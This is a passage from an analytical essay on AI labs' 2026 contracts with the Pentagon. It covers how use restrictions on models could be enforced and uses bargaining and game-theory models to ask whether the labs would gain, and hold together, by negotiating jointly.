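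OpenAI also relies on keeping its models in the cloud, arguing that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. Astral Codex Ten's contributors answer that a model in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) takes a more moderate view, that cloud networks can run automated decision systems but are easier to cut off if something goes wrong. Cloud deployment therefore gives a lab some control over autonomous weapons but does not rule them out.

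The buyer gives up little by accepting engineers on site, because it gets their help. The engineers may notice misuse, but Altman told his employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and secrecy rules may keep them from telling colleagues who lack a clearance about it. Engineers are also poor auditors of systems they help build, and Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that under the contracts they work "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance and targeting.

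An audit would let someone examine how the military has used a model. The labs mostly cannot do this on classified networks. Anthropic cannot see what the military does with Claude there, and even OpenAI's classifiers have access only to what reaches the model, so they may not show where a database came from or what an officer later does with the model's answer.

A clause is worth less when the supplier cannot see how the buyer uses its model. Suppose a forbidden use is worth $10 million to the buyer, and discovery would cost it $50 million in penalties and embarrassment. If the buyer weighs only these sums, the clause deters it when the chance of discovery is above one in five. The chance may be far lower if the supplier sees nothing and the users keep their work secret. The clause still has some value, because most officials follow written rules and a whistleblower can point to a definite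 breach, but a lab should not give up much to get it.

Outsiders have trouble establishing even what the parties signed. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the OpenAI document with the request for "minimal refusal rates" was the contract in force, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低* (2026). Both parties call the document a draft. Labs bargaining jointly would need a better way to confirm one another's contracts than public statements.

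### Termination, liability and price

OpenAI says it could end its contract if the government broke the terms. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy calls this freedom the only way to enforce the contract and notes that Anthropic had negotiated assuming it had the same freedom. The government responded by banning Anthropic and designating it a supply chain risk.

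Termination also comes too late to prevent a breach, because the lab can respond only after discovering that the military has used the model in a forbidden way. Once the military has built its work around a system, the government may not let the lab withdraw it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

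The same dependence makes the buyer fear termination. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's account of when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic was and saw the risk of losing access. A joint demand for stronger termination rights would therefore be a bad trade for the labs. The Pentagon would fight hard to prevent every supplier from being able to leave at once, and the labs would still have no protection at the moment of misuse. They would give up little by comparison if they accepted a long notice period, which Amodei in effect offered in February.

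Liability terms decide who pays when something goes wrong. Ordinary federal contracts usually require a contractor to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards, but that default does not bind the labs' 2025 agreements. Even a clause that only repeats the law may help a lab. Tillipman explains that OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of a stranger's constitutional rights, but it could claim a breach of its own agreement. It would have trouble proving its losses, though, because the people under surveillance suffer most of the harm. The passages OpenAI has published do not settle who would pay if a model's error killed someone.

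Price is the easiest term to check, since each lab knows what it charges and the government publishes many of its awards. But price was hardly in dispute, and a joint minimum price would plainly be price fixing.

### Whether suppliers should have a veto

The Pentagon holds that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses its tools. Hegseth wrote that soldiers would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". In a conceptual paper, Wei and Shu similarly argue that a state should keep authority over every part of an AI-supported decision, including what the model refuses to do. They write that a supplier can unintentionally erode that authority by updating its product or by being able to withdraw it.

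The argument would be stronger if Congress had settled these questions. Autonomous weapons are governed mainly by a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite, and an intelligence agency decided for itself how far a Supreme Court ruling applied to data it buys. In both cases, leaving the decision to the law largely means leaving it to the buyer. Duffy and Tillipman both conclude that Congress should set the limits, and neither thinks a company's contract is an adequate substitute.

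The Pentagon also fears that a supplier's restrictions could make a model fail during an operation, and Reuters reported that the appeals court majority took this fear seriously. The danger is real where the supplier controls the safeguards. But the Pentagon expelled Anthropic, which could not switch off Claude on classified networks, and signed with OpenAI, which says it has full discretion over its own safeguards there. Unless unpublished terms let the Pentagon override OpenAI, fear of a sudden shutdown does not explain the choice well.

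Anthropic's argument that surveillance law lags behind AI has merit. Amodei points out that intelligence agencies have acknowledged the privacy concerns about bought data and that members of both parties in Congress oppose such purchases. But Congress has not turned that opposition into law, and a lab that acts as though it had is substituting its own judgement for the legislature's. An AI company has no special expertise in how much privacy citizens should give up for security.

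A developer has particular expertise in whether its product works, and Anthropic based its exception for fully autonomous weapons on reliability. Amodei accepts that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. A limit based on reliability can expire when test results improve, which makes it easier to defend than a permanent veto. Astral Codex Ten adds an objection that would remain even if the weapons were reliable. A force of obedient machines would follow an illegal order to fire on protesters, which human soldiers can refuse.

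Suppliers also claim a seller's ordinary freedom to set conditions. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that a buyer who dislikes such conditions can contract elsewhere. This is a good defence of one lab acting alone, but it is weaker when all the leading labs insist on the same condition, because the buyer then has no alternative. A condition set jointly is close to public policy, so the labs would need to keep their demands narrow and be able to justify them to people who never elected them.

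### Terms that could carry a common stand

A suitable term should be short, because every qualifier gives the Pentagon something to renegotiate with each lab separately. It should also be the same for every lab. Control over safeguards is not, since OpenAI runs its own, while Google has agreed to adjust its settings on request. Someone must be able to check compliance without learning military secrets. Finally, the term should burden the buyer little, so that accepting it is easier than breaking up the group.

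A ban on bulk analysis of purchased data about Americans can be written briefly and would suit every lab. Purchases leave invoices, so an inspector with a security clearance could check much of the Pentagon's compliance. But the Pentagon would find the ban hard to accept, since it let its talks with Anthropic fail partly over this point.

A requirement that a person approve each target would be easier for the Pentagon to accept in principle, given Michael's statement that it has always believed in human oversight of its weapons. Inspectors could check a log of the approvals and how long each one took. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a "five-second rule" because an operator with less time may approve whatever the machine suggests. The clause would need an exception for systems such as ships' missile defences, which have to react faster than that.

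Inspection alone would be the easiest term for the military to accept. A cleared inspector, independent of both the labs and the units using the models, could report only whether the military had kept to the contract. This would not prohibit any operation, and it would give the military a record of what its suppliers' models had done and refused to do. The labs would learn whether their existing limits are working before risking a joint refusal in order to get stricter ones.

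## Working out whether bargaining together would pay

A joint refusal makes sense for the labs only if it gets them more than separate contracts would. Days before Anthropic's deadline in February 2026, the national security law site Just Security urged Google and OpenAI to join Anthropic in rejecting the Pentagon's demand. Its article, *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, argued that only a few frontier models exist and that this "scarcity creates leverage, but only if it is exercised collectively". Economists have long studied similar problems, such as suppliers selling to a supermarket chain or hospitals dealing with an insurer. Their methods suggest that bargaining together would strengthen the labs' position under some conditions and weaken it under others.

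### How two sides split a gain

The usual starting point is a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Each side has a disagreement payoff, which is what it ends up with if the talks fail. Suppose a lab's model is worth V to the Pentagon, and that without a contract the lab would end up with L and the Pentagon with B. If the lab gets x from the contract, the Pentagon gets V − x. (For simplicity, serving the Pentagon costs the lab nothing.) Nash's solution is the x that makes the product of the two sides' gains, (x − L)(V − x − B), as large as possible. The two gains always add up to the same total, so their product is largest when they are equal:

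x = L + ½(V − L − B)

Each side gets what it would have without an agreement (its disagreement payoff) plus half the surplus, which is the value the agreement adds. If the model is worth 100 and both sides would otherwise have nothing, each gets 50.

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) reaches the same split without assuming the product, which may look arbitrary. In its model, two people take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a small risk that the talks will collapse. As that risk shrinks, the agreement approaches Nash's solution.

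Nash extended the theory to threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Suppose the Pentagon can impose a penalty that would lower the lab's payoff by 40. The lab's disagreement payoff falls to −40, so it gets −40 + ½(100 + 40), or 30. The threat alone reduces the lab's payoff by 20, half the penalty, even if the Pentagon never carries it out. If imposing the penalty would also lower the Pentagon's payoff by 10, for example because its staff would lose a tool they rely on, the lab gets 35.

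The theory assumes that a side that makes a threat is bound to carry it out if talks fail. Labs have had more reason to assume this since September 2026, when the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, as Reuters reported.

### Three labs and one buyer

Suppose the Pentagon values having any one lab at $100 million a year, any two at $120 million and all three at $130 million. The labs' models do much the same work, so the second and third add little. Economists call such products substitutes.

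When the labs bargain separately, each expects the other two to sign. Losing one lab would reduce the value to the Pentagon from 130 to 120, so each lab's marginal contribution is 10, and it gets half of that, or 5. Together, the three labs get 15 and the Pentagon keeps 115. If the labs bargain as a group, the Pentagon would lose all 130 without a deal, so the group gets half of that, or 65.

Labs that bargain alone are also more exposed to threats. With a marginal contribution of 10 and a threatened penalty of 40, a lab would get −40 + ½(10 + 40), or −15. It would sign a contract that left it worse off than if it had never dealt with the Pentagon, because refusing would leave it at −40.

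The example so far leaves out every other supplier. Even if no big technology company would sell to it, the Pentagon would still have open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It has already deployed dozens of them, according to Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026). Small companies are also eager to sell. Stone's *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026) reported that defence AI startups were suddenly getting calls from generals and combatant commanders.

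Suppose an outsider of this kind is worth 80 on its own, all four suppliers together are worth 135, and the outsider and any two of the labs are worth 128. Each lab now adds only 7 and gets 3.5 if it bargains separately, which makes 10.5 for the three. If they bargain together, the Pentagon stands to lose 55, the difference between 135 and 80, and the group gets 27.5. Joint bargaining still pays, but the labs gain 17 from it instead of 50.

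This calculation assumes that the outsider would charge the same after the labs walked out. But it would probably raise its price once it had no competition, which would make a walkout more expensive for the Pentagon and strengthen the group's bargaining position.

The calculation also assumes that the Pentagon can use the outsider's model while it keeps negotiating with the labs. If it had to end the talks for good before turning to the outsider, the labs would do better. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argued that such an option affects the deal only if the bargainer would really take it, and people in their experiment behaved much as the theory predicts. Half of 135 is 67.5, less than the 80 the Pentagon could get by leaving, so the labs would have to give it 80 and would keep 55. But the Pentagon can run several models at once, so the lower figure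 of 27.5 is more realistic.

### Where the rule comes from and how far to trust it

This logic comes from economists' work on when suppliers gain from merging. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Bilateral Monopolies and Incentives for Merger*, studied two competing firms that each bargain with a supplier over the price of an input. Inderst and Wey (2003), in *Bargaining, Mergers, and Technology Choice in Bilaterally Oligopolistic Industries*, studied several suppliers facing several buyers. Both found that merging gives suppliers more bargaining power if their products are substitutes and less if they are complements (worth more together than apart).

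The example uses the formulas from Ide (2024), *Revisiting the Impact of Upstream Mergers with Downstream Complements and Substitutes*. Suppliers gain from bargaining jointly when the buyer would lose more by missing all of them at once than the sum of what it would lose by missing each one alone. In the first example, the buyer would lose 130 by missing all three labs, far more than the 30 it gets by adding up the loss of 10 for each lab alone. But the labs would be allied, not merged, so any of them could still sign alone.

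The size of the gain depends on how one models the separate talks. In Inderst and Wey's model, the parties divide the value according to the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties could come together. Under this rule, the three labs would get 42.5 by bargaining separately, rather than 15, because each lab's share also reflects what it adds when the others have not yet signed. They would still do better by bargaining together, which would get them 65.

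No rule for more than two bargainers is as widely accepted as Nash's rule for two. Rasmusen notes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020) that Nash's axioms extend to larger groups, but that no model of the groups' actual offers and refusals has become standard. Binmore and colleagues describe an example in which three patient people take turns proposing how to divide a cake, and any division can be a stable outcome. The labs would face a similar three-way problem in dividing their 65. The labs' example is therefore better evidence that a group of substitutes gains by bargaining together than of how much it gains.

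### When bargaining together backfires

Suppose instead that the models do different jobs that depend on one another, so that two labs are worth only 50 to the Pentagon while all three are worth 130. Any one lab can now take away 80 by leaving. If the labs bargain separately, each gets half of that, or 40, for a total of 120. If they bargain together, they get half of 130, or 65 in total, because they can then charge only once for completing the set instead of once per lab.

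| Invented case | Value of all suppliers | The three labs' total, separately | The three labs' total, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 130 | 15 | 65 |
| Substitutes, with an outsider | 135 | 10.5 | 27.5 |
| Complements | 130 | 120 | 65 |

The rule for separate bargaining is less reliable when the labs are strong complements. If two labs were worth only 30, the three separate fees would add up to 150, and the Pentagon would rather buy nothing than pay that for three labs worth 130 together. The Shapley value avoids this problem. If two labs are worth 50 and a single lab is worth nothing, it gives the three labs a total of 85 when they bargain separately, which is still more than the 65 they would get by bargaining together.

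The leading models look much more like substitutes. In 2026 the Pentagon moved intelligence work from Claude to competing models. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that the models "each have different attributes depending on the mission", according to Vincent. But a buyer that can move the same work from one model to another does not need all of them.

A model and the cloud service that hosts it are complements. For example, Claude ran in Amazon's Top Secret cloud on the classified networks, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*. If a model and a cloud are worth 100 together and nothing apart, each company can get 50 by bargaining alone, but the two get only 50 in total if they bargain together. A lab that wants better terms would therefore gain more from allying with other labs than with its host.

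The Pentagon has agreements with several cloud companies and can substitute one for another, so they too could gain by bargaining as a group. Google is harder to classify because it makes models and also runs a cloud.

Ide adds that products users like to have together can still be substitutes for the buyer, because of their effect on everything else it offers. Suppose military staff use one model for writing and another for coding on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. They might keep using the platform if either model disappeared, but stop if both did. Losing both models would then deprive the Pentagon of the whole platform's value, so the two labs would gain by bargaining together even though their models do different jobs.

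American hospitals provide some evidence for this. An insurer can perhaps sell a plan that lacks one popular hospital but not one that lacks two, even if they are in different towns. Ide cites a study in which hospitals raised their prices to insurers by 17% after a hospital group from another area bought them, and another that found increases of 7–9% after mergers across markets within a state. The effect varies between buyers. After two hospitals in North Carolina merged in 1998, two insurers paid substantially more, one paid the same and one paid notably less. Under Ide's theory, the other hospitals in each insurer's network could explain the difference, but the study of this merger lacked the data to check.

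### Countervailing power

The best-known defence of organising against a powerful trading partner comes from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. In *American Capitalism* (1952), he argued that power on one side of a market gives the other side a reason to build power of its own, which he called "countervailing power". This challenged the textbook doctrine that competition among many sellers is what protects consumers and workers. The chapter on the subject reappears in Galbraith (2001), *The Essential Galbraith*.

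*Countervailing Power* (Snyder, 2008) includes among his examples a grocery chain that forces food producers to lower their prices and carmakers that do the same to steel companies. The labs would instead be sellers organising against a large buyer.

A buyer with monopsony power holds down the price by buying less than would be best for society. *Bilateral Monopoly, Two-Sided Markets, and the E-Books Conspiracy* explains that collusion among sellers turns competition into monopoly when the customers are small, but creates a bilateral monopoly when the buyer is a monopsonist. In a bilateral monopoly, one seller faces one buyer, and each tries to restrict trade to its own advantage.

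The idea was controversial from the start, and the economist George Stigler criticised it in 1954. Snyder notes that economists still have no standard model of bargaining between two powerful sides, and that it is still unclear whether final consumers share in what the newly organised side wins. The American Antitrust Institute's *Countervailing Power* (2020) goes further and argues that two concentrated sides have a shared incentive to exclude rivals and charge consumers more. The labs and the Pentagon could likewise agree on terms that suit them both but keep smaller developers out and cost taxpayers more.

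The invented example supports the critics on one point. All three labs are worth 130 to the Pentagon however they bargain, so joint bargaining over price creates no new value and moves 50 from the government to some of the richest companies in the country. The public case for joint bargaining therefore has to depend on contract terms that protect someone other than the labs.

Snyder also reports evidence that size alone does not give a buyer power. In studies of medicines and hospital services, large buyers got discounts only where suppliers competed. The Pentagon's power over a lab would likewise depend less on its budget than on whether another lab can do the work.

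### From price to contract terms

The same arithmetic applies to clauses that limit what the Pentagon may do with a model, because they make the model less valuable to it. Suppose a lab would rather have no contract than one without a certain clause. If the lab's marginal contribution is 10, the Pentagon will give up at most 10 to keep the lab, in money and concessions combined. If the clause reduces the model's value to the Pentagon by 4, the Pentagon can accept it and the lab can still charge up to 6. The Pentagon would reject a clause that reduces the value by 12, even if the lab gave the model away.

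Three labs bargaining together could win a clause that costs the Pentagon up to 130, or up to 55 if the outsider is available. The group could therefore win a clause that costs 30, which no lab could win alone. For such clauses, Just Security is right that only collective action gives the labs enough leverage. But it overstates the need for collective action on cheap clauses and on price, since labs bargaining separately in the example do get something.

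A lab can get a contract clause it wants by charging less, but only if its price is high enough to cut. Anthropic was already offering Claude to civilian agencies for $1 in 2025, which left almost no room for a discount.

A clause also restricts the Pentagon more when more labs insist on it. If only one lab bans the bulk analysis of purchased data about Americans, an analyst can run the same data through a competitor's model, so the Pentagon loses little by agreeing and the public gains little. If every capable supplier insists on the ban, the Pentagon has to give up the analysis or do it with a worse model. A lab can win some clauses by itself mainly because they change so little. Anthropic's demand in February was an exception, because Claude was then the only model on the classified networks and the Pentagon could not move the forbidden work to another model.

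A buyer may also care more about the principle than about the product. Officials told Axios in February that they would not compromise on "all lawful use", and one admitted that the dispute also helped to show the other three labs what to expect in their own talks. If the Pentagon had given way to Anthropic, it would have lost some uses of Claude and encouraged OpenAI, Google and xAI to ask for the same limits.

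Suppose the Pentagon puts a value of 150 on the principle that suppliers do not decide how the military uses their products. It would rather lose all three labs, which are worth 130 to it, than give in. A joint demand would then leave the labs with no contracts, whereas they would have earned 15 by bargaining separately. If the principle is worth only 40 to the Pentagon, the joint demand succeeds.

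The Pentagon's conduct suggests it values the principle highly but is willing to compromise on it. It expelled the only lab on its classified networks despite the considerable inconvenience, yet within days it accepted some limits on surveillance in OpenAI's contract and let the company keep its own safeguards. It may be more willing to grant a limit it can describe as existing law than one that looks like a supplier's veto.

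Joint bargaining would change this calculation in two opposite ways. If all the labs are already bargaining together, the Pentagon gains nothing by punishing one to deter the others. But giving in to the group could set a more damaging precedent, because makers of drones or satellites might then form groups of their own.

### Who can afford to wait

Nash's rule leaves out time. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, had two sides take turns making offers, with every round of delay reducing the value of a deal to each of them. Suppose a deal one round later is worth a fraction *a* of its present value to the lab and a fraction *b* to the Pentagon. When it is the lab's turn, it offers the Pentagon exactly what the Pentagon could get by refusing and waiting. If the lab keeps a share x when it makes the offer and the Pentagon keeps y when its turn comes, then 1 − x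 = by and 1 − y = ax. Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − b)/(1 − ab)

If each round of delay reduces the deal's value by 10% for the lab and 20% for the Pentagon, a lab that makes the first offer gets 71% of the total. If the percentages are swapped, it gets 36%. The two sides agree at once because both know that the more patient side does better. Rubinstein also considered a fixed cost for each round, such as a legal bill. In that case, the side with the lower cost gets everything if it makes the first offer, however small the difference in cost.

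Delay could cost a lab much more than its current contract. Each of the 2025 agreements had a ceiling of $200 million, while Anthropic alone now takes in billions of dollars every quarter from all its customers, so the contracts by themselves seem to give the labs little reason to hurry. But a lab could also lose later government business, which Anthropic had expected to bring in billions over five years. The penalty added to the cost of delay by giving commercial customers a reason to hesitate for as long as the dispute lasted.

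A lab that refuses alone may profit from it. The Schneier on Security essay suggests that Anthropic's public stand was quite possibly worth the lost contracts, since a reputation for principle attracts consumers and businesses. If every lab refused, none would stand out, so they would lose part of this benefit.

Delay leaves the Pentagon with older models while the technology improves every few months. But it still had a model to use during the 2026 dispute. The military had built Claude too deeply into its classified systems to remove it at once, so it kept using the model in the war with Iran, as Abiri notes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026). Delay would have hurt the Pentagon much more if Anthropic had been able to switch Claude off.

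The Pentagon also had less need to wait for Anthropic than it appeared. *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, by thezvi, quotes a New York Times report that the Pentagon had reached a framework with OpenAI before the 27 February deadline. A joint stand would have had to include OpenAI before that framework existed.

### How replaceable Claude turned out to be

The removal of Claude gives a rough measure of one lab's marginal contribution. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that in mid-February an official conceded the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications.

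Many users, including Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors, thought Claude was better than the alternatives, according to the Reuters report in The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026). A longer passage of the report, in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), describes some users as slow to give up Claude and others as preparing to return to it once the dispute ended. One contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

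Estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude varied widely. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American in March that "it's simple to swap out the models". But the Pentagon also has to recertify the systems built around a model, which contractors expected to take months. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) gave the longest estimate.

The Pentagon took a little over seven months to replace Anthropic's tools. By 5 October it had stopped using them and moved to other models, according to the BBC report in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). 정 (2026) reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was part of several systems.

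It is less clear whether the replacements are as good. Michael's praise for them is not impartial, and another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. This is weak evidence that Claude itself is better, because the official blamed GenAI.mil, which did not let staff build agents or connect the models to their email.

In February, Anthropic was closer to the single lab worth 100 in the example than to one of three labs that each add 10. Contrary to Just Security's claim, it had considerable leverage without allies, but only until the Pentagon could install a replacement. Anthropic still failed to win its clause, either because the Pentagon cared more about the principle than about several months of disruption or because the Pentagon was already counting on OpenAI.

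If OpenAI, Google and xAI had also refused in February, the Pentagon could have moved its classified work only to open-weight models and smaller companies. The same refusal would give the labs less leverage now, because all three have signed agreements to supply models for the classified networks. While those agreements last, the Pentagon can keep using the models it has as it argues about new terms. The labs would have more leverage when the agreements come up for renewal, or when the Pentagon wants a new model that they do not yet have to supply.

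## Testing whether the labs would hold together

In the invented example, three labs get 65 by bargaining together and 15 by bargaining separately, but they get 65 only if none of them takes a separate deal. Each lab must decide whether to keep to the joint terms without being sure what the others will do. Game theory describes two versions of this problem, and a remedy that works for one may fail for the other.

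### Two payoff tables

Suppose two labs each choose between holding out for the red lines and signing an any-lawful-use contract. The numbers measure everything a lab cares about, including revenue, reputation and the red lines. Lab A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Lab B holds out | Lab B signs |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds out** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Lab A signs** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

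If Lab B holds out, Lab A gets 10 by signing and 6 by holding out. If Lab B signs, Lab A gets 2 by signing and nothing by holding out. Each lab does better by signing whatever the other does, so both sign and get 2 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held out. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, developed this game in 1950 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). In the usual story, the players are two suspects who each do better by betraying the other.

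The second game, the stag hunt, is named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The only difference from the first game is that a lab that signs while the other holds out gets 5 instead of 10.

| Stag hunt | Lab B holds out | Lab B signs |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds out** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **Lab A signs** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Lab A now does best by copying Lab B. If Lab A thinks Lab B will hold out with probability q, it expects 6q from holding out and 5q + 2(1 − q) from signing, so it should hold out if q is above two-thirds. Labs in a stag hunt like this one therefore need confidence in one another. That confidence would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where a lab does better by signing even if it is certain the others will hold out.

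### Which table fits the labs

The best evidence would be what a lab does when it is sure that its rivals will hold out. The events of February 2026 come close to such a test only for xAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms before any of its three rivals had. That fits a prisoner's dilemma, although xAI may have expected the others to follow. OpenAI signed after xAI, and Google signed after both, so their decisions fit either table.

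Anthropic fits neither table, since it held out alone and took the penalty. The four labs seem to value the red lines so differently that no single table describes them all. A joint stand would depend on OpenAI and Google, the two labs that may have based their choices on what the others did. Axios reported a week before the deadline that the labs still negotiating were deliberating internally about their terms, which suggests the answer was not obvious to them.

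Better evidence would be the contract language that OpenAI and Google proposed before they knew what their rivals would accept, or their own estimates of how many staff and customers they would lose by signing. With the payoffs in the first table, a lab whose rival holds out would do better to hold out too only if signing made it lose more than 4.

The public reaction to OpenAI's contract gives a rough idea of that damage. *Same Stance, Different Dance*, by the newsletter writer mayaakim, reports that about 2.5 million people pledged to join a boycott and that one-star reviews ran 775% above average. Making a pledge takes little effort, so the first number overstates the damage. OpenAI tightened its surveillance language within days, which suggests the reaction hurt, but it kept the contract.

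### When repeated dealing holds a group together

Government contracts come up for renewal, so a lab that signs while the other holds out faces the consequences at the next round. In the first table, a lab gets 10 if it signs while the other holds out, 6 if both hold out, 2 if both sign and 0 if it holds out alone. Game theorists call these payoffs T (temptation), R (reward), P (punishment) and S.

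Suppose each lab holds out until the other signs, and from then on signs at every renewal. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a payoff in the next round is worth today as a fraction of the same payoff now. A lab that keeps holding out gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A lab that breaks ranks gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding out is at least as good if

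R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the numbers in the first table, the threshold is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or 0.5. Suppose a payoff loses 15% of its value with each year of waiting, partly because money is worth more now than later and partly because the lab may no longer be at the frontier. If the contracts come up every three years, the factor per round is 0.85³, or 0.61, which is above the threshold, so the group holds together. If the Pentagon raises T to 14 by making a separate deal more attractive, the threshold rises to 8/12, or 0.67, and the group breaks up.

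| Contracts renewed | Factor per round | T = 10 (needs 0.50) | T = 14 (needs 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 0.85 | Holds | Holds |
| Every three years | 0.61 | Holds | Breaks |
| Every five years | 0.44 | Breaks | Breaks |

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests checking for this whenever people seem stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. With T at 10 and renewal every three years, two labs that both use the grim trigger get 15.5 each over the whole future. A lab that always signs gets 13.2 if its partner uses the grim trigger and 5.2 if its partner also always signs. A lab that uses the grim trigger with a partner that always signs gets 3.2. Each lab therefore does best by copying the other, and it should hold out if it thinks the other is more than 46% likely to do so.

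The condition shows only that a group can hold together. It also assumes that the labs never know which round is the last. If they did, each would sign in that round. With no later cooperation to protect, each would also sign in the round before, and so on back to the first.

A grim trigger also assumes that if one lab breaks ranks and signs, the others will sign too, so the first soon has competition. Anthropic could not credibly threaten this, because it refused to sign even when threatened with expulsion. The lab most committed to the red lines was therefore the least able to punish others for abandoning them. If all of OpenAI's rivals had been like Anthropic, OpenAI could have kept its payoff of 10 in every round. The threat had to come from Google, which did sign two months later.

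### Large awards and secret terms

*A dynamic theory of countervailing power* (Snyder, 1996) studies how a buyer's size affects sellers who collude on price. It starts from a standard result for N identical sellers that share the business equally while they collude. Any seller can take all the business by charging slightly less, after which competition removes everyone's profit. With T = 1, R = 1/N and P = 0, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/N. The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.75 for four. For seven, the number of companies in the Pentagon's May announcement, it is 0.86, which is slightly too high to meet even with yearly renewal. Most of those seven do not make frontier models, so the real threshold is probably lower, but every capable supplier the Pentagon adds makes a joint stand harder to maintain.

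Snyder then lets the buyer postpone its orders and place them all at once. Suppose the Pentagon skips a renewal and offers two rounds of work together. With the earlier numbers, a lab that breaks ranks now gains 8 immediately instead of 4, while the losses it can expect from punishment in later rounds are still worth only 6.4 today. The group would therefore hold together for an ordinary award but not for a double one. In Snyder's model, the buyer doesn't need to wait, because the mere possibility of waiting forces the sellers to lower their price in advance.

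His opening example comes from the economists Scherer and Ross. In 1955 and 1956, five makers of the antibiotic tetracycline each bid $19.1884 a bottle to the US Veterans Administration, whose largest order was for 30,000 bottles. In October 1956 the armed services' medical purchasing agency asked for 94,000 bottles in its first order. Two firms kept to the old price, but Bristol-Myers bid $18.97 and Lederle bid $11.00.

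Postponing purchases would be worse for the Pentagon than it was for a buyer of antibiotics, because the Pentagon would have to use ageing models in the meantime. But it can award several years of work in one contract, which would make it more profitable for a lab to break with the others without delaying any purchases.

Secret terms weaken a group because the other labs cannot punish a concession they don't know about. Suppose a lab secretly accepts softer terms and its rivals find out only after the next renewal. The lab gets T twice before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With T at 10, δ would have to be at least 0.71, so the group that held together at 0.61 would now break up. A full round's delay is pessimistic but not absurd, since the agreements of summer 2025 became public only in September 2026, through The Intercept's lawsuit.

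### A divide-and-conquer offer, step by step

So far the Pentagon has only offered every lab the same contract. It can do better by treating the labs differently from one another. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) lists the ways an outsider can stop a group from cooperating, including bribes, penalties and sabotaging communication.

In the best-known model, from *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991), a monopolist asks 100 customers to promise not to buy from a future rival. If the rival needs at least 15 customers to produce efficiently, the monopolist needs only 86 to sign. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, because the rival will stay away anyway. All the customers may therefore sign for almost no payment, even though they would all be better off if everyone refused.

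The monopolist can also approach customers one at a time. In their second example, it needs 90 of the 100 to sign and earns 10 from each customer if the rival stays away, while each customer loses 14. Compensating 90 customers would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 it would earn. But if it has already paid 70 of them, it needs only 20 more, at a cost of 280, to earn another 300 from the 30 who remain. Everyone can see that it would pay this, so the next ten customers cannot stop it by refusing, and they sign for nothing. Once the plan is clearly going to succeed, even the first 70 have no reason to insist on payment.

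These models need adapting because they describe a seller dividing buyers, whereas the Pentagon is a buyer dividing sellers. Customers in the models are harmed because a rival seller never enters the market, while a lab is harmed because the Pentagon needs it less each time another lab signs. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) offers a more general framework, in which one party contracts with many and each contract affects what the others would get by refusing.

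The adapted version uses the earlier example, in which one lab is worth 100 to the Pentagon, two are worth 120 and all three are worth 130. Each lab gets 21.7 from the joint deal.

1. The Pentagon offers one lab 22, slightly more than its share of the joint deal, and the lab signs.
2. The two remaining labs can now add only 30 between them. Together they could get half of that, or 7.5 each. The Pentagon offers one of them 8, and it signs.
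3. The last lab adds 10 and gets half of it, 5.

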